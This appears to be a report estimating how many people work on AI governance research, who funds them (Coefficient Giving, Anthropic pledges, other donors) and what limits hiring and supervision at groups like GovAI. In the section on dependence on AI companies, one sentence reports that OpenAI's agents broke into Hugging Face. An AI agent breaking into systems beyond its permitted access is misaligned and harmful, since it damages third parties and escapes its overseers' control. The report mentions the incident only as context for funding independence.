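Kim and colleagues then added search terms for the kinds of AI system that the EU's AI Act bans or classes as high-risk, such as "facial recognition" for biometric systems and "education" or "vocational" for AI in teaching. These searches returned 1,048 results. After reading the titles and abstracts, they rejected 490 of them, or 47%, which gives some idea of how many results were irrelevant. Removing duplicates left 510 publications.

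If the same share of the original 6,000 were irrelevant, about 3,200 would remain. The true number could easily be lower, since adding a term like "law enforcement" probably screens out irrelevant papers, such as those on gene regulation. It could also be higher, because Web of Science leaves out many reports by think tanks and governments.

Most of this literature may not concern catastrophic risks. Of the publications that passed the check, 186 were about education, 86 about systems that could manipulate people, 64 about worker management and 64 about systems that could exploit vulnerable people. Kim and colleagues studied AI systems rather than the general-purpose models inside them, so they had no search category for training-compute thresholds, which researchers at GovAI work on. These papers would be more useful to a ministry writing rules for AI in schools than to a funder worried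 about losing control of advanced AI.

Turning papers into people requires some guesses. Suppose each of the 3,200 papers has three authors, which makes 9,600 author credits. Some people write several papers, and Lotka's law, an old rule about scientific publishing, describes how many. It predicts that the number of people with X papers is

C ÷ Xⁿ,

where C is the number with exactly one paper and n is usually about 2. In *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers*, McAleese found that n = 2.3 best matched posts on the Alignment Forum, a website for technical AI safety research. With that value and a maximum of ten papers each, the average author has 1.64 papers, so 9,600 credits correspond to about 5,900 people. About 72% of them have written just one paper on the subject.

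These people produce much less than 5,900 full-time researchers would. If each paper took four person-months, the 3,200 papers took about 1,070 person-years, or about 210 FTEs over five years. At eight person-months per paper, the figure would be about 430. On these assumptions, academic publishing adds a few hundred FTEs, roughly as many as the independent groups on McAleese's list contribute.

Some bibliometric studies use the term "AI governance research" differently. Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, define it as technical and applied research on safety and reliability, before or after a company releases a model. They found 1,178 such papers among 9,439 papers on generative AI from five companies and six American universities between January 2020 and March 2025. Their definition includes training models to behave as intended and testing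 them, which Dafoe would call technical safety research. Adding these papers to Kim and colleagues' total would therefore combine two fields.

A large literature can contain very little on an important question. For *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap* (2026), Pozniak and Sania screened 79,954 records from 2018 to April 2026, looking for ways to test AI systems that help governments conduct foreign policy. The records came from AI conferences, work on AI governance and safety, and writing related to statecraft, so the total is not a count of governance papers. They found 12 relevant papers, or about one in every 6,700 records. An official who wants to know whether an AI adviser would misread a rival's signals in a crisis therefore has little research to consult.

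### The compliance profession

The largest figures for the AI governance workforce are for compliance work. Before the EU finished its AI Act, the IAPP, an international association for privacy professionals, predicted that employers would soon need "hundreds of thousands" of AI governance professionals. These professionals put rules into practice inside organisations, for example by checking whether a bank's lending model complies with the law.

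The IAPP drew on its experience with privacy law, where demand for staff rose sharply after regulators began requiring organisations to appoint qualified people. It put the resulting worldwide shortage in the tens of thousands. Similar rules for AI could have a similar effect, but the prediction of hundreds of thousands is much less certain, and the IAPP has an interest in it because it trains and certifies people for these jobs.

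Almost none of this work is research, so a large compliance profession does not mean that many people are studying whether the rules work. Compliance work can be good preparation for research, though. Someone who has spent years filling in risk assessments may know better than any academic which questions companies can answer honestly, and could become a good researcher fairly quickly.

The table puts the main definitions side by side.

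| Who counts | Approximate number | What the number measures |
|---|---|---|
| Staff at the independent research groups on McAleese's list, after the discount for the Leverhulme Centre | 265 | FTEs in September 2025 |
| Everyone on McAleese's non-technical list | 489 | FTEs in September 2025 |
| The same, if the list misses half of the field | 980 | FTEs in September 2025 |
| Authors of academic papers on governing or regulating AI | 5,900 | People who had published by October 2024, equal to perhaps 210 FTEs |
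| AI governance professionals, according to the IAPP | Hundreds of thousands | Predicted demand, mostly for compliance work |

The first three rows are the most relevant to someone deciding whether to study treaties on advanced AI. Someone choosing between research posts on algorithmic bias would be joining a much larger field, which includes many of the academics in the fourth row.

### Part-time researchers

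The weakest part of every estimate is how it counts part-time researchers. McAleese counts two half-time researchers as one, which is sensible but requires knowing how many hours people work, and staff pages rarely list those hours.

Estimates for the Leverhulme Centre vary widely depending on how people who also work elsewhere are counted. In 2022 McAleese found seven senior research fellows and 14 research fellows connected with the centre, many of whom worked at other organisations. McAleese first estimated 10 FTEs, then cut the figure to 5 and later 4 after readers objected. The 2025 count was 25. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, also at Cambridge, had three full-time researchers and four affiliates, and McAleese counted only the three. If each affiliate worked there one day a week, the total would be 3.8 FTEs.

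Fellows are another large group that is mostly missing. 80,000 Hours cites an estimate that programmes will train about 2,000 AI safety research fellows in 2026, along with about 300 fellows in other kinds of work. Most of the research fellows probably do technical projects. Several hundred people a year finish governance and policy fellowships, according to an estimate mentioned earlier. If 500 people each spent three months on a full-time fellowship, they would add 125 FTEs, almost half the 265 in the recount. If they worked half-time, they would add about 63. Many fellows spend part of that time learning the subject or working in a government office, so the research they do amounts to less than either figure.

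Publication records can't establish how many people work on AI governance either. Strauss and colleagues divided the credit for each paper among its authors' institutions, so a company with two of a paper's four authors was credited with half a paper. This reduced the size of their sample by about two-fifths. The method avoids counting a joint paper several times, but it doesn't measure how long each author worked on it, which may range from an afternoon to six months.

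Some people would find it hard to say how many hours they spend on AI governance. A lawyer who writes about data protection may spend half the year on questions that also apply to AI without thinking of them as AI governance. A civil servant may work on AI every day for a month before a bill's deadline and then not again for a year. Two honest people with the same job could give very different answers.

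The estimate of 210 FTEs from academic papers amounts to less than 4% of the working time of 5,900 people. If those people spent a tenth of their time on AI governance, they would provide 590 FTEs, more than everyone on McAleese's list. Surveying a random sample of authors and policy staff would be better than guessing from web pages, particularly if they were asked about specific projects and how many weeks each one took.

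## How much money there is and who controls it

GovAI spent about $300,000 for each full-time employee in 2025. At that rate, the 265 people in the recount of independent research groups would cost about $80 million a year. Donors pay for most of their work. The largest donors are Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, an American couple who fund Coefficient Giving through their foundation, Good Ventures. Moskovitz made his fortune as a co-founder of Facebook.

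Much more money may be coming. By the time Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026, its founders and employees had promised to give away stock worth well over $100 billion. Most of them cannot sell much of that stock before spring 2027, and the founders have not decided who will receive theirs.

### An estimate for each source

Most funders publish one total for AI safety, so the money for governance research has to be estimated from the number of people it pays. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a digest from a website where people fund projects in public, gives a rough idea of how funding is split among donors. The listed funders gave about $566 million to AI safety of every kind in 2025, including $409 million (72%) from Coefficient. If Coefficient paid the same share of the $80 million for independent governance groups, it provided about $57 million and other donors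 about $22 million.

McAleese's governance list also included 85 FTEs in government offices, who would cost about $26 million at GovAI's spending per head. The 20 people at OpenAI and Google DeepMind would cost $6 million at that rate, or $20 million if each cost $1 million. The earlier estimate of 210 to 430 academic FTEs adds $32 million to $65 million if universities spend $150,000 a year on each, including overheads.

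| Who pays | Rough yearly spending on governance research, 2025 |
|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $57 million |
| Other foundations and donors | $22 million |
| Governments, for staff in their own offices | $26 million |
| AI companies, for their own staff | $6 million to $20 million |
| Universities | $32 million to $65 million |
| Total | About $140 million to $190 million |

These figures could easily be wrong by a factor of two. If McAleese's list misses half the field, the first two rows should double. The gaps in the list also affect the company and government rows.

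The government row would be far larger if it included technical work. Britain's AI Security Institute has £66 million a year. According to *A genealogy of AI safety*, government money for the whole field overtook philanthropy around 2023, as institutes and funding agencies in Britain, Canada, Australia, the United States and the EU joined in. The same analysis found that governance funding grew ahead of governance publications. This fits the history of CSET, which received its first grant before it had published anything. But a count of papers also leaves out briefings and testimony.

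### What Coefficient spends on governance

Coefficient Giving's best-known totals are its commitments of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 to technical AI safety, security and field-building (work that brings people and organisations into the field). Its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) gives the technical safety team's share as $46 million in 2024 and $157 million in 2025. The remaining $122 million and $194 million were for security and field-building, with no separate figure for governance.

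Coefficient's main AI fund lists 189 grants for 2025, worth $324.3 million. If the technical team's $157 million came entirely from that fund, about $167 million remained for governance, policy and everything else the fund supports. This rough upper limit on governance spending is almost three times the $57 million in the table.

Part of the difference comes from timing. In 2026 Coefficient renewed its support for Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, with $68 million over three years. A list of grants by year counts the whole sum in 2026, but Epoch will spend about $23 million a year. The $167 million also includes grants to advocates and others who try to change policy without doing research. So $57 million is the better guess for research, and the true figure is unlikely to be as high as $167 million unless Coefficient made many unpublished governance grants.

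A few people make most of the decisions about this money. Until mid-2026, Luke Muehlhauser ran all of Coefficient Giving's AI governance and policy grantmaking. Caleb Watney, who co-founded a Washington think tank that Coefficient supported early on, is taking over American AI policy (Coefficient Giving, *Introducing Our New Managing Director of Public Policy, Caleb Watney*, 2026). Muehlhauser keeps AI governance and international policy. A typical Coefficient grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it.

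### What the Trace database leaves out

Manifund also runs Trace, a public database of AI safety grants. *Announcing Trace* reported in August 2026 that the database held more than 4,500 grants from over 700 funders, worth $2.8 billion in total. By 1 November the total had reached $3.5 billion, though some of the increase probably came from older grants that Manifund had only just found. 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety* puts all philanthropic funding for AI safety up to mid-2026 at less than $5 billion, so Trace may cover most of it.

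Manifund's *Trace* database is less useful for measuring governance research. It tracks donations, so it does not count a law professor's salary or the wages of DeepMind's policy staff. The AI Security Institute is the only government body among its named sources, so it also omits the EU AI Office's budget, for example.

Some private donors are hard to track too. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, which pools money from several donors to pay for urgent projects, has given an estimated $47 million, but Trace itemises only 9% of that, and the rest is Manifund's guess. Coefficient's public list also left out its largest AI safety grant, $160 million for a new organisation called Resolution.

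Any total for governance funding also depends on how each grant's subject is labelled. Software assigns most of the labels, and Manifund warns that they may be wrong. Epoch AI would be hard even for a careful person to label, because it tests models, collects data and studies the economics of AI. Muehlhauser was one of the two people who recommended its $68 million grant, which suggests that the grant was for governance, but much of the work is technical measurement. Whether that grant is counted as governance could change the total by nearly as much as the independent groups spend in a year.

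### How far one donor dominates

Benjamin Todd estimated in January 2025 that a single donor supplied more than half of philanthropic funding for AI safety. 80,000 Hours cites an estimate that Coefficient provided well over half through 2024. In 2025, Coefficient provided 72% of the giving that Manifund lists. Manifund expects Coefficient to give $1 billion of a total of about $1.85 billion in 2026, or 54%.

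A standard way to measure concentration is to square each funder's share of the total, add up the squares and divide one by the result:

effective number of funders = 1 ÷ (s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²).

The effective number of funders measures how concentrated the money is. If four funders each gave a quarter, it would be 4. For the listed funders it was 1.8 in 2025, and on the expected figures it will be 3.0 in 2026.

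The improvement in 2026 depends partly on the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI. Manifund expects $250 million from it, but the foundation had not published its list of AI resilience grants by 1 November. Without that money, Coefficient's share would be 62%. The listed figures count some grants twice, such as when one funder gives to another, but Manifund doubts that this changes the overall picture.

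Counting funders can also hide a single donor's influence. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which organises grant rounds for wealthy donors, recommended $63.13 million in its main round in 2026. Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, provided $34.10 million of it, and Moskovitz provided the other $29.03 million. A think tank with one grant from Coefficient and another from this fund may therefore depend on Moskovitz for both. However, donors other than Good Ventures provided more than $200 million of the money that Coefficient directed across all causes in 2025.

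Relying on one donor is risky even if the donor is generous and sensible. For example, 80,000 Hours mentions that Good Ventures stopped funding some of Coefficient's smaller causes. A single funder can also determine which questions researchers study, based on its view of which policies are useful. Since experts disagree about even basic goals in AI governance, there is a good case for having several funders with different views.

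The other donors favour different kinds of work. Tallinn wants to restrict AI development, and his priorities include speed limits, liability laws and off-switches. Macroscopic, a Swiss nonprofit that planned to give up to $100 million in 2026 across all its causes, names AI governance as its only AI programme. The Astralis Foundation, based in Britain and Sweden, pays for governance work in Europe and Asia, including the European team at the Institute for Law & AI. It planned to direct about $100 million in 2026.

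But researchers can apply to only a few of these funders. Six of the funders on Manifund's list accept general applications, and together they expect to give about $142 million in 2026, or 8% of the total. Coefficient has open calls for training programmes, events and new organisations, but Muehlhauser's team closed its call for governance proposals so that its staff could work on projects of their own design. Astralis and Longview Philanthropy, an adviser to large donors, also mostly find their own grantees. Knowing a grantmaker therefore helps considerably, and researchers without such contacts may do better with the small funders.

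Open applications also have problems. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 process caused confusion and delays, and its organisers did not make some grants that its evaluators had recommended. They later set up a panel of outside organisations that can comment on disputed proposals but not veto them.

### Pledged, projected and spent money

Anthropic sold 980 million shares at $83 each in its November listing. That price valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, counting every share and option. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) separates three sources of charitable money from Anthropic.

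Anthropic has already put 846.8 million shares, worth about $74 billion on 23 November, into the Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, a company it wholly owns. Anthropic has not announced when the fund will start giving money away.

Anthropic employees have pledged an estimated $23 billion in shares. The company matches gifts from longer-serving staff three to one and gifts from newer staff one to one, which would add about $53 billion at a share price of $95.

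Anthropic's seven founders have pledged 80% of their personal shares. *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) bases its estimate on the last private share price in October. At the listing price a month later, the same pledge was worth $112 billion. In its filing with the American financial regulator, Anthropic calls the pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, so the founders have no legal duty to give anything.

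*AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports that Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, expects new AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy for all causes. His projection assumed that both Anthropic and OpenAI would go public. Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe made a similar estimate in May 2026, of at least $37 billion a year. Both forecasts are based on the value of a few companies, so a fall in AI shares would lower them.

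| Money | Amount | Status in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient's AI grants in 2025 | $409 million | Committed, with some still to be spent |
| Coefficient's AI grants in 2026 | Over $1 billion | Expected by the end of the year |
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | $74 billion | Shares set aside, with no date for grants |
| Anthropic employees' pledges and company match | $76 billion at $95 a share | Pledged, mostly out of reach until spring 2027 |
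| Anthropic founders' pledges | $112 billion at the listing price | Revocable |
| Berger's projection for American philanthropy | $40 billion a year | A forecast for all causes |

Adding up these rows would double-count money, because the founders' and employees' gifts would also supply much of the $40 billion a year. Most of the money may go to causes other than AI governance. In *AI workers just got together and donated $40 million*, Fore (2026) describes a gift to improve the lives of factory-farmed animals. In *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, Pollard (2026) reports that charities working on global poverty and wild animals are also preparing for donations from AI wealth.

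Anthropic's own giving so far includes little governance research. The closest is the $200 million it has committed to studying and addressing AI's effects on jobs, which could benefit a labour economist but probably not someone who studies treaty verification. Another $150 million pays for fellows who help nonprofits use AI, and $40 million went to Public First Action, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards.

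Older foundations are also taking more interest in AI. In October 2025 the MacArthur Foundation, the Ford Foundation and eight others promised $500 million over five years for Humanity AI, a joint programme on AI's effects on democracy, education, work, culture and security. That would average $100 million a year, a large sum for the wider field. The money will pay for many things besides research, and the foundations chose broad social questions over the catastrophic risks that Coefficient concentrates on.

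Grant totals can include money that funders have approved but not yet paid. Manifund cites a report that the OpenAI Foundation had approved more than $750 million in grant agreements by late September 2026, of which it had paid out nearly $200 million. Those grants covered all the foundation's programmes, and AI safety is only one of them.

Spending by existing funders has grown quickly. In March 2026 Coefficient Giving warned that its AI giving might not rise dramatically that year. By September it expected to commit more than $1 billion across technical safety, security and field-building, including $352 million in August. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's main round was more than twice the upper end of its estimate. These increases came before Anthropic went public, so they do not depend on anyone honouring pledges to donate Anthropic shares.

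### How many researchers the money could pay for

The number of people a sum can support is

yearly money ÷ full yearly cost of one person.

GovAI's annual budget came to $300,000 per staff member, counting managers, recruiters and event organisers. At that rate, $100 million would pay for 333 staff for a year. The research team had 17 people, and GovAI's total spending came to about $700,000 per researcher. On that basis, $100 million would cover one year of work by about 143 researchers and everyone who supports them, or five years of work by 29 researchers and their support.

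The $700,000 figure is high partly because GovAI trains dozens of fellows a year. A group that only did research could cost less. But salaries may rise, since Coefficient is encouraging its grantees to pay more. If the cost per employee rose by half, from $300,000 to $450,000, the same $100 million would pay for 222 staff instead of 333.

If Berger is right, American philanthropy will gain $40 billion a year. If 1% of that went to AI safety, it would come to $400 million a year. Independent governance groups spent about 14% as much as the listed AI safety funders gave in 2025. The same share of the $400 million would be $56 million a year, enough for about 187 staff, including 80 researchers. Independent groups now have perhaps 150 to 250 full-time governance researchers, so that number would grow by between a third and a half.

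If the whole $400 million went to governance research, it would pay for about 570 researchers, more than twice the present number. If donors gave AI safety only 0.1% of their new money and governance kept its usual share, the money would pay for eight. The number of researchers funded depends much more on what the new donors care about than on whether the total is $37 billion or $40 billion.

### Why grants lag behind donations

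Pledged shares can take years to fund researchers' salaries. Most Anthropic shareholders may have to wait up to 180 days after the listing to sell, and the founders up to a year. Many employees will then put shares into donor-advised funds, charitable accounts that give the donor an immediate tax deduction. The law sets no deadline for these funds to pass the money on to working charities.

Julian Hazell, who spent two and a half years making governance grants at Coefficient, guessed in March 2026 that only 30 to 60 full-time equivalents (FTEs) worldwide were finding and evaluating AI safety projects for donors to fund. He spent about 20 minutes on the estimate and had little confidence in it. His estimate was 70 to 90 with managers and advisers included. Manifund's later list has about 140 FTEs, but it includes operations and communications staff and divides Coefficient's support staff among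 Coefficient's causes. Only 43 of Coefficient's 119 grants staff are on AI teams.

Divided among 30 to 60 grantmakers, the $566 million of 2025 came to between $9 million and $19 million each. With the same number of grantmakers, the $1.85 billion expected in 2026 would come to between $31 million and $62 million each. At $2 million a grant, a grantmaker responsible for $31 million would have to choose 15 or 16 projects a year. That may be too many for one who designs each project and then finds someone to run it, which can take months.

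Coefficient has tried to get more done with its existing staff. It cut several steps from its approval process and committed $10 million to a new mathematics institute 12 days after the first conversation. It also makes larger grants. The average published grant from its main AI fund rose from $1.7 million in 2025 to $3.2 million in the first part of 2026. Larger grants use fewer staff hours per dollar, because assessing a legal scholar who needs $80,000 takes almost as long as assessing a think tank that needs $8 million. But they favour organisations that already know how to spend several million dollars.

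In September 2026, Coefficient Giving still named staff time as the main limit on its work. Muehlhauser said earlier that year that his hiring rounds often ended with fewer hires than planned, and Coefficient extended one deadline because too few people had applied. He expected a new AI grantmaker to direct more than $30 million in their first year, and argued that without that hire the money would usually sit in an account for another year.

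Hazell thought the shortage was mainly of people with about six years' experience who could set a strategy and manage others. Many bright young people applied, but funders were slow to trust them with large sums. A manager can check a junior researcher's paper before others read it, but funders may take a year to notice that they misjudged a founder. Muehlhauser partly disagreed. He had hired four people during or soon after university who went on to direct a great deal of money, although he needed more managers before he could hire many others like them. Some candidates also choose AI companies, which pay far more.

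80,000 Hours adds that there is very little formal training in grantmaking and that even junior posts require knowledge of the field. It strongly recommends the career, but its advice to researchers is not entirely impartial, because Coefficient is its main funder and a former Coefficient employee wrote the article. Still, its account of how hard these jobs are to get agrees with what the applicants and the funders report.

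A part-time evaluator for the Survival and Flourishing Fund doubted that more full-time grantmakers were needed. He named five organisations that he thought could each use another $10 million, and asked why Coefficient did not just give them the money. The fund hires people for a month or two to distribute millions of dollars. He argued that Coefficient could do the same if this works, and that the fund should stop if it does not.

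Muehlhauser gave several reasons why a good organisation might still be short of money. It may want donors other than Coefficient, be waiting for another review after a recent grant, or want more money for work that falls below Coefficient's standard. Muehlhauser's team was also spending more time on creating new projects, which short-term evaluators rarely do. These reasons are reasonable, but the standard matters most, because a funder that turned down fewer proposals could spend its money faster with the same staff.

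Peter Favaloro, who made technical safety grants at Open Philanthropy, agreed that having too few grantmakers had limited its giving. But when he and his colleagues looked for the opportunities they were missing, they were surprised by how few excellent projects were ready for funding. If the same is true of governance, more grantmakers will help mostly by getting new projects started, and less by reading more applications.

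Coefficient's chief executive planned to add about 70 people across all causes in 2026, but its careers page had no open roles on 15 October. It may have filled the posts, or it may have lacked managers for more recruits. An experienced researcher who wants to become a grantmaker may therefore not find a vacancy, even though grantmakers are in short supply.

### Depending on the companies under study

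AI governance researchers may be paid with money made from the success of the companies they recommend rules for. Stan worries that independent scrutiny of AI companies is becoming tied to their valuations. Stan cites Redwood Research, a technical safety group that OpenAI brought in to help investigate how OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Coefficient funds Redwood, and Berger expects the next large increase in philanthropy to come from AI shares.

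The simplest form of dependence is a direct grant from a company. If Anthropic pays an economist to study job losses from AI, the economist may worry about losing the next grant by reporting that Anthropic's products have put people out of work. The Public Benefit Fund could create the same problem on a much larger scale, since Anthropic owns it. So could the OpenAI Foundation, where an OpenAI co-founder leads the AI resilience programme.

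Donors who own shares in AI companies have a less direct influence, but it may matter more. Suppose a think tank gets most of its budget from Anthropic employees and is considering whether to recommend a law that would delay new models by six months. The law could reduce the value of its donors' shares, and the think tank's director would notice this even if nobody made a threat. Some donors may want the law anyway, because many people at AI companies worry about AI's dangers, but the director still has to guess how they will react.

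Funding can disappear when asset prices fall, even if the donors have no wish to influence research, a danger that has been familiar since FTX collapsed. The Public Benefit Fund holds 846.8 million Anthropic shares, so each one-dollar fall in the share price reduces the fund's value by about $850 million, more than all the AI safety giving that Manifund lists for 2025. The price fell by $9.53 between the end of the first day of trading and the end of the third, which reduced the fund's value by about $8 billion.

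Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic. Pollard reports that he and Tuna moved their stake to a nonprofit in 2025 so that they would not profit from it personally. In October 2026 Coefficient announced that it and Good Ventures would by default keep no shares in the AI and biosecurity companies they invest in, and would donate them to the Against Malaria Foundation instead. They say this keeps their AI policy funding independent of any financial interest in the companies it affects.

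Giving up personal profit removes one reason for Moskovitz to want weak rules for Anthropic. But the nonprofit that received his stake is undisclosed, and if it pays for AI research, its budget will still rise and fall with Anthropic's shares. By contrast, when Coefficient gives shares to a malaria charity, neither Coefficient's profits nor its AI budget depends on those shares. The charity, which has no say over AI policy, takes the financial risk.

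Astralis goes further and accepts no money from major AI companies or their employees. It also refuses money from governments and from political parties active in AI policy. It has well over a dozen donors, none of them dominant. Researchers it funds have less reason to worry that recommending strict rules for Anthropic will offend their funder. But Astralis cannot take any of the $23 billion that Anthropic's employees have pledged. Its target for 2027 is $100 million in grants.

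Not every group could follow its example, because too little money is unconnected to the industry. A group can still limit how much it takes from donors with AI shares. If those donors halved their gifts, a group that relied on them for 80% of its budget would lose 40% of its income, while one that relied on them for 30% would lose 15%, which it might cover from reserves without laying anyone off. Long grants also help. Epoch AI's three-year grant should let it keep paying its staff if AI shares crash next year, as long as Coefficient already has the cash.

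## What limits hiring and supervision in existing groups

GovAI spent $11.9 million in 2025, almost twice the $6.07 million it spent in 2024, but its full-time staff grew by only a third, from about 30 to 40. Some of the extra money paid for a new London office and more than twice as many fellows, so the slower growth in staff is not a sign of waste. Still, doubling a think tank's budget won't necessarily double its staff within a year.

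More money removes some limits on hiring within months but hardly affects others. GovAI publishes enough about its staff and vacancies for readers to examine most of these limits. However, it is larger and better funded than most groups in the field, and a smaller group may simply lack money for salaries.

### How fast GovAI has grown

GovAI had about 20 full-time staff at the start of 2024, according to its *Annual Report 2024* (2025). In late November 2026 its *Team* page listed 60 people, some of whom may work part-time. GovAI had planned to add up to 30 staff over the coming years, and it seems to have added about 20 of them in eleven months.

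GovAI's 60 people include 11 established researchers, from Research Fellows up to the director of research. Another 16 are visiting researchers, mostly Research Scholars on one-year posts. Five research managers look after fellows and projects, and the other 28 do everything else, from recruitment to legal work. GovAI had planned to enlarge its research team of 17 by 25–50% during 2026, to between 21 and 26 people. It now has 27 researchers if the visiting researchers are counted.

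An existing group can grow quickly if it hires recruiters and office staff first. But more than half of GovAI's researchers are visitors who came partly to learn, and the other 11 are best able to supervise them.

Washington will be a harder test because GovAI wants to expand its US policy research team there from five people to dozens. If the team grew by 50% a year, it would take about four years to reach 24 people. To reach 24 people in three years, with a quarter of the team leaving each year, GovAI would have to hire about 30 people.

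GovAI has also started training people in Washington, where it took 13 fellows in fall 2025 and 17 in summer 2026. Its part-time US AI Policy Program is for people who already work in Congress, the executive branch or think tanks. Three cohorts have finished it and a fourth will graduate in December 2026.

The part-time programme is free and lasts 12 weeks, with three hours of reading and two hours of evening sessions a week. Most of each participant's 60 hours is reading or group work, so GovAI can add participants without finding a senior researcher for each one. The programme makes officials better informed but does not produce research.

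### Applicants for each place

| Year | Applications to GovAI's fellowships | Fellows | Applications per place |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 670 | 24 | 28 |
| 2024 | 9,700 | 36 | 269 |
| 2025 | 18,000 | 81 | 222 |

GovAI's lower count of 74 fellows would give 243 applications per place in 2025. By either count, GovAI accepted less than 0.5% of applications.

Much of the fourteenfold increase between 2023 and 2024 probably came from wider advertising, because the number of people who could do the work cannot have grown that much. *Centre for the Governance of AI DC Fellowship 2025/2026 ($18,000 stipend)* (Ogar, 2025) advertised the first Washington fellowship on Opportunity Desk, a website that lists opportunities from around the world. Someone who finds a fellowship that way may know very little about AI policy.

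Many people also apply to several programmes. *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results* (yeedrag, 2025) describes one applicant's attempts at several AI safety programmes in a single season. If five programmes have 100 places each and the same 1,000 people apply to all of them, every programme has ten applicants per place, even though there are only two people per place overall.

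Even so, GovAI probably turns away many capable people. If only 2% of its 18,000 applications in 2025 were strong, it had 360 strong applicants, or more than four for every place. GovAI also noticed more applications in 2024 from mid- and late-career professionals in neighbouring fields. A general lack of interest in AI governance clearly does not limit its intake.

Large numbers of applications also take a long time to review. Someone who spent five minutes on each of the 18,000 applications would need 1,500 hours, most of a working year. GovAI saves time by using a 20-minute automated reasoning test and giving a paid work test only to those who pass the first round. Applicants spend far longer on each application, and yeedrag spent about 22 hours on one to MATS.

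Selection can also go wrong for reasons unrelated to ability. yeedrag applied to SPAR, a research programme run by Kairos, and at first was not accepted onto any project. Two mentors who had interviewed yeedrag were surprised, because they had misunderstood how selection worked. yeedrag got a place after contacting Kairos. One case cannot show how common such mistakes are, but a programme with hundreds of applicants per place would rarely notice them.

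### How other programmes compare

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, runs a fellowship much like GovAI's. It had 29 fellows in 2025, five of them senior. Longterm Wiki (2026), a reference site that uses software to check its entries, also reports more than 5,600 applicants, but the check did not confirm this figure. If the figure is right, the fellowship had about 193 applicants per place, close to GovAI's ratio.

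cleverhack's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026) cites acceptance rates of roughly 3–10% at selective full-time AI safety programmes and about 20% at part-time remote ones. These are much higher than GovAI's rate. Most of the programmes are technical, and an applicant who must pass a programming test is less likely to apply on a whim. The gap is therefore weak evidence that governance places are harder to get for someone who is qualified.

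| Programme | Length | Pay | Who supervises |
|---|---|---|---|
| GovAI, Washington | 3 months | $21,000, or about $1,750 a week | A researcher from GovAI or its network, plus a research manager |
| IAPS | 3 months | $18,000, or $24,000 for senior fellows | An AI policy expert, plus an IAPS manager |
| ERA, Cambridge | 10 weeks | A stipend, meals, transport and visa costs | A mentor |
| MATS | 12 weeks, with a possible 6 to 12 months more | $1,250 a week, plus housing or help with it | A mentor, plus a research manager |
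| Horizon | 1 or 2 years | $113,000 a year for most fellows | A manager in the host office |

ERA covers both AI safety and governance, while MATS is mainly technical. Horizon can expand most easily without taking up the time of the field's senior researchers, because most of its fellows' managers work outside the field.

Stipends are a small part of the cost of training. At $21,000 each, stipends for another 81 fellows would cost GovAI $1.7 million, about 14% of what it spent in 2025. A single large donor could easily pay that, but GovAI would still have to find people to supervise the fellows.

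### Senior researchers' time

In its *DC Winter Fellowship 2027* advertisement, GovAI promises each fellow a supervisor from its staff or network. Fellows explore the subject for two weeks, choose a project with their supervisor's help, and then meet the supervisor every week. A beginner who wants to study export controls needs someone who can tell them early if an official has already tried the idea or if the data doesn't exist.

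GovAI has not published the number of fellows per supervisor, but its staff numbers give a rough upper limit. *UK Winter Fellowship 2026 Wrap-Up* (GovAI, 2026) reports 36 fellows in London. If GovAI's 11 established researchers had supervised all of them, each would have had three or four. GovAI planned to run its London and Washington fellowships at the same time that summer. With 36 fellows in London again and the 17 in Washington, each researcher would have had almost five.

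The hours needed for supervision are less alarming. If each fellow takes two hours of a supervisor's time a week for 12 weeks, including reading drafts, a hundred fellows a year would need 2,400 hours. The 16 visiting researchers would need about 1,500 more at the same rate over a whole year. Each of the 11 supervisors would then spend about 350 hours a year on supervision, or a fifth of their working time. If everyone needed four hours a week, it would be two-fifths, and the supervisors' own research would suffer badly.

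GovAI avoids some of this by using outside supervisors. In 2024 it said its fellows' growing skill and the quality of their work had allowed it to "significantly expand" external supervision. This complicates the supervision model described earlier, in which more applicants help only if they are more likely to stay. Better applicants may also attract supervisors, because an outside expert is more willing to spend an hour a week on someone who will produce a useful paper.

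A funder could add some supervision quickly by paying a retired official or a professor for a few hours a week, which might be enough for one or two fellows. Developing someone who can set a research agenda and judge whether a policy would do good takes longer. In its *Research Fellow* advertisement, GovAI asks for established expertise, broad familiarity with the field and, typically, several years of relevant research or policy experience. Research Fellows must also supervise juniors, so each hire adds to GovAI's capacity to train others.

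### Managers and support staff

Like MATS, GovAI gives part of the supervisor's job to research managers. In Washington, it wants one manager for around every ten fellows, in cohorts of about 20. If a fellow has spent five weeks on a literature review, for example, the manager can notice, and the supervisor can spend the weekly meeting on the fellow's argument.

Someone from another field can learn this work quite quickly. GovAI's *Michael Bennett* page describes a research manager who was a winter fellow earlier in 2026, after ten years as a political philosopher. Bennett already knew how academics plan and finish research. Finding someone within a year who could set the research agenda for the whole Washington office would be harder.

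GovAI's open and recently closed job listings in November 2026 suggest that it needs managers. Apart from research posts, fellowships and a post for people starting new organisations, it listed five jobs: a head of hiring, a talent programme manager, a chief of staff for Washington, and two research managers. For four of the five, it was willing to appoint someone to a more junior version of the job first, which may mean that it was short of experienced candidates.

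GovAI says the roles most in demand across the field include operations and communications staff, research and programme managers, and policy engagement professionals. In its new Applied Track, people with such experience spend three months on a practical project, often for another organisation. Organisations that have provided projects include the AI Security Institute and Coefficient Giving. An experienced events manager, for example, needs to learn only enough about AI governance to work with policy researchers.

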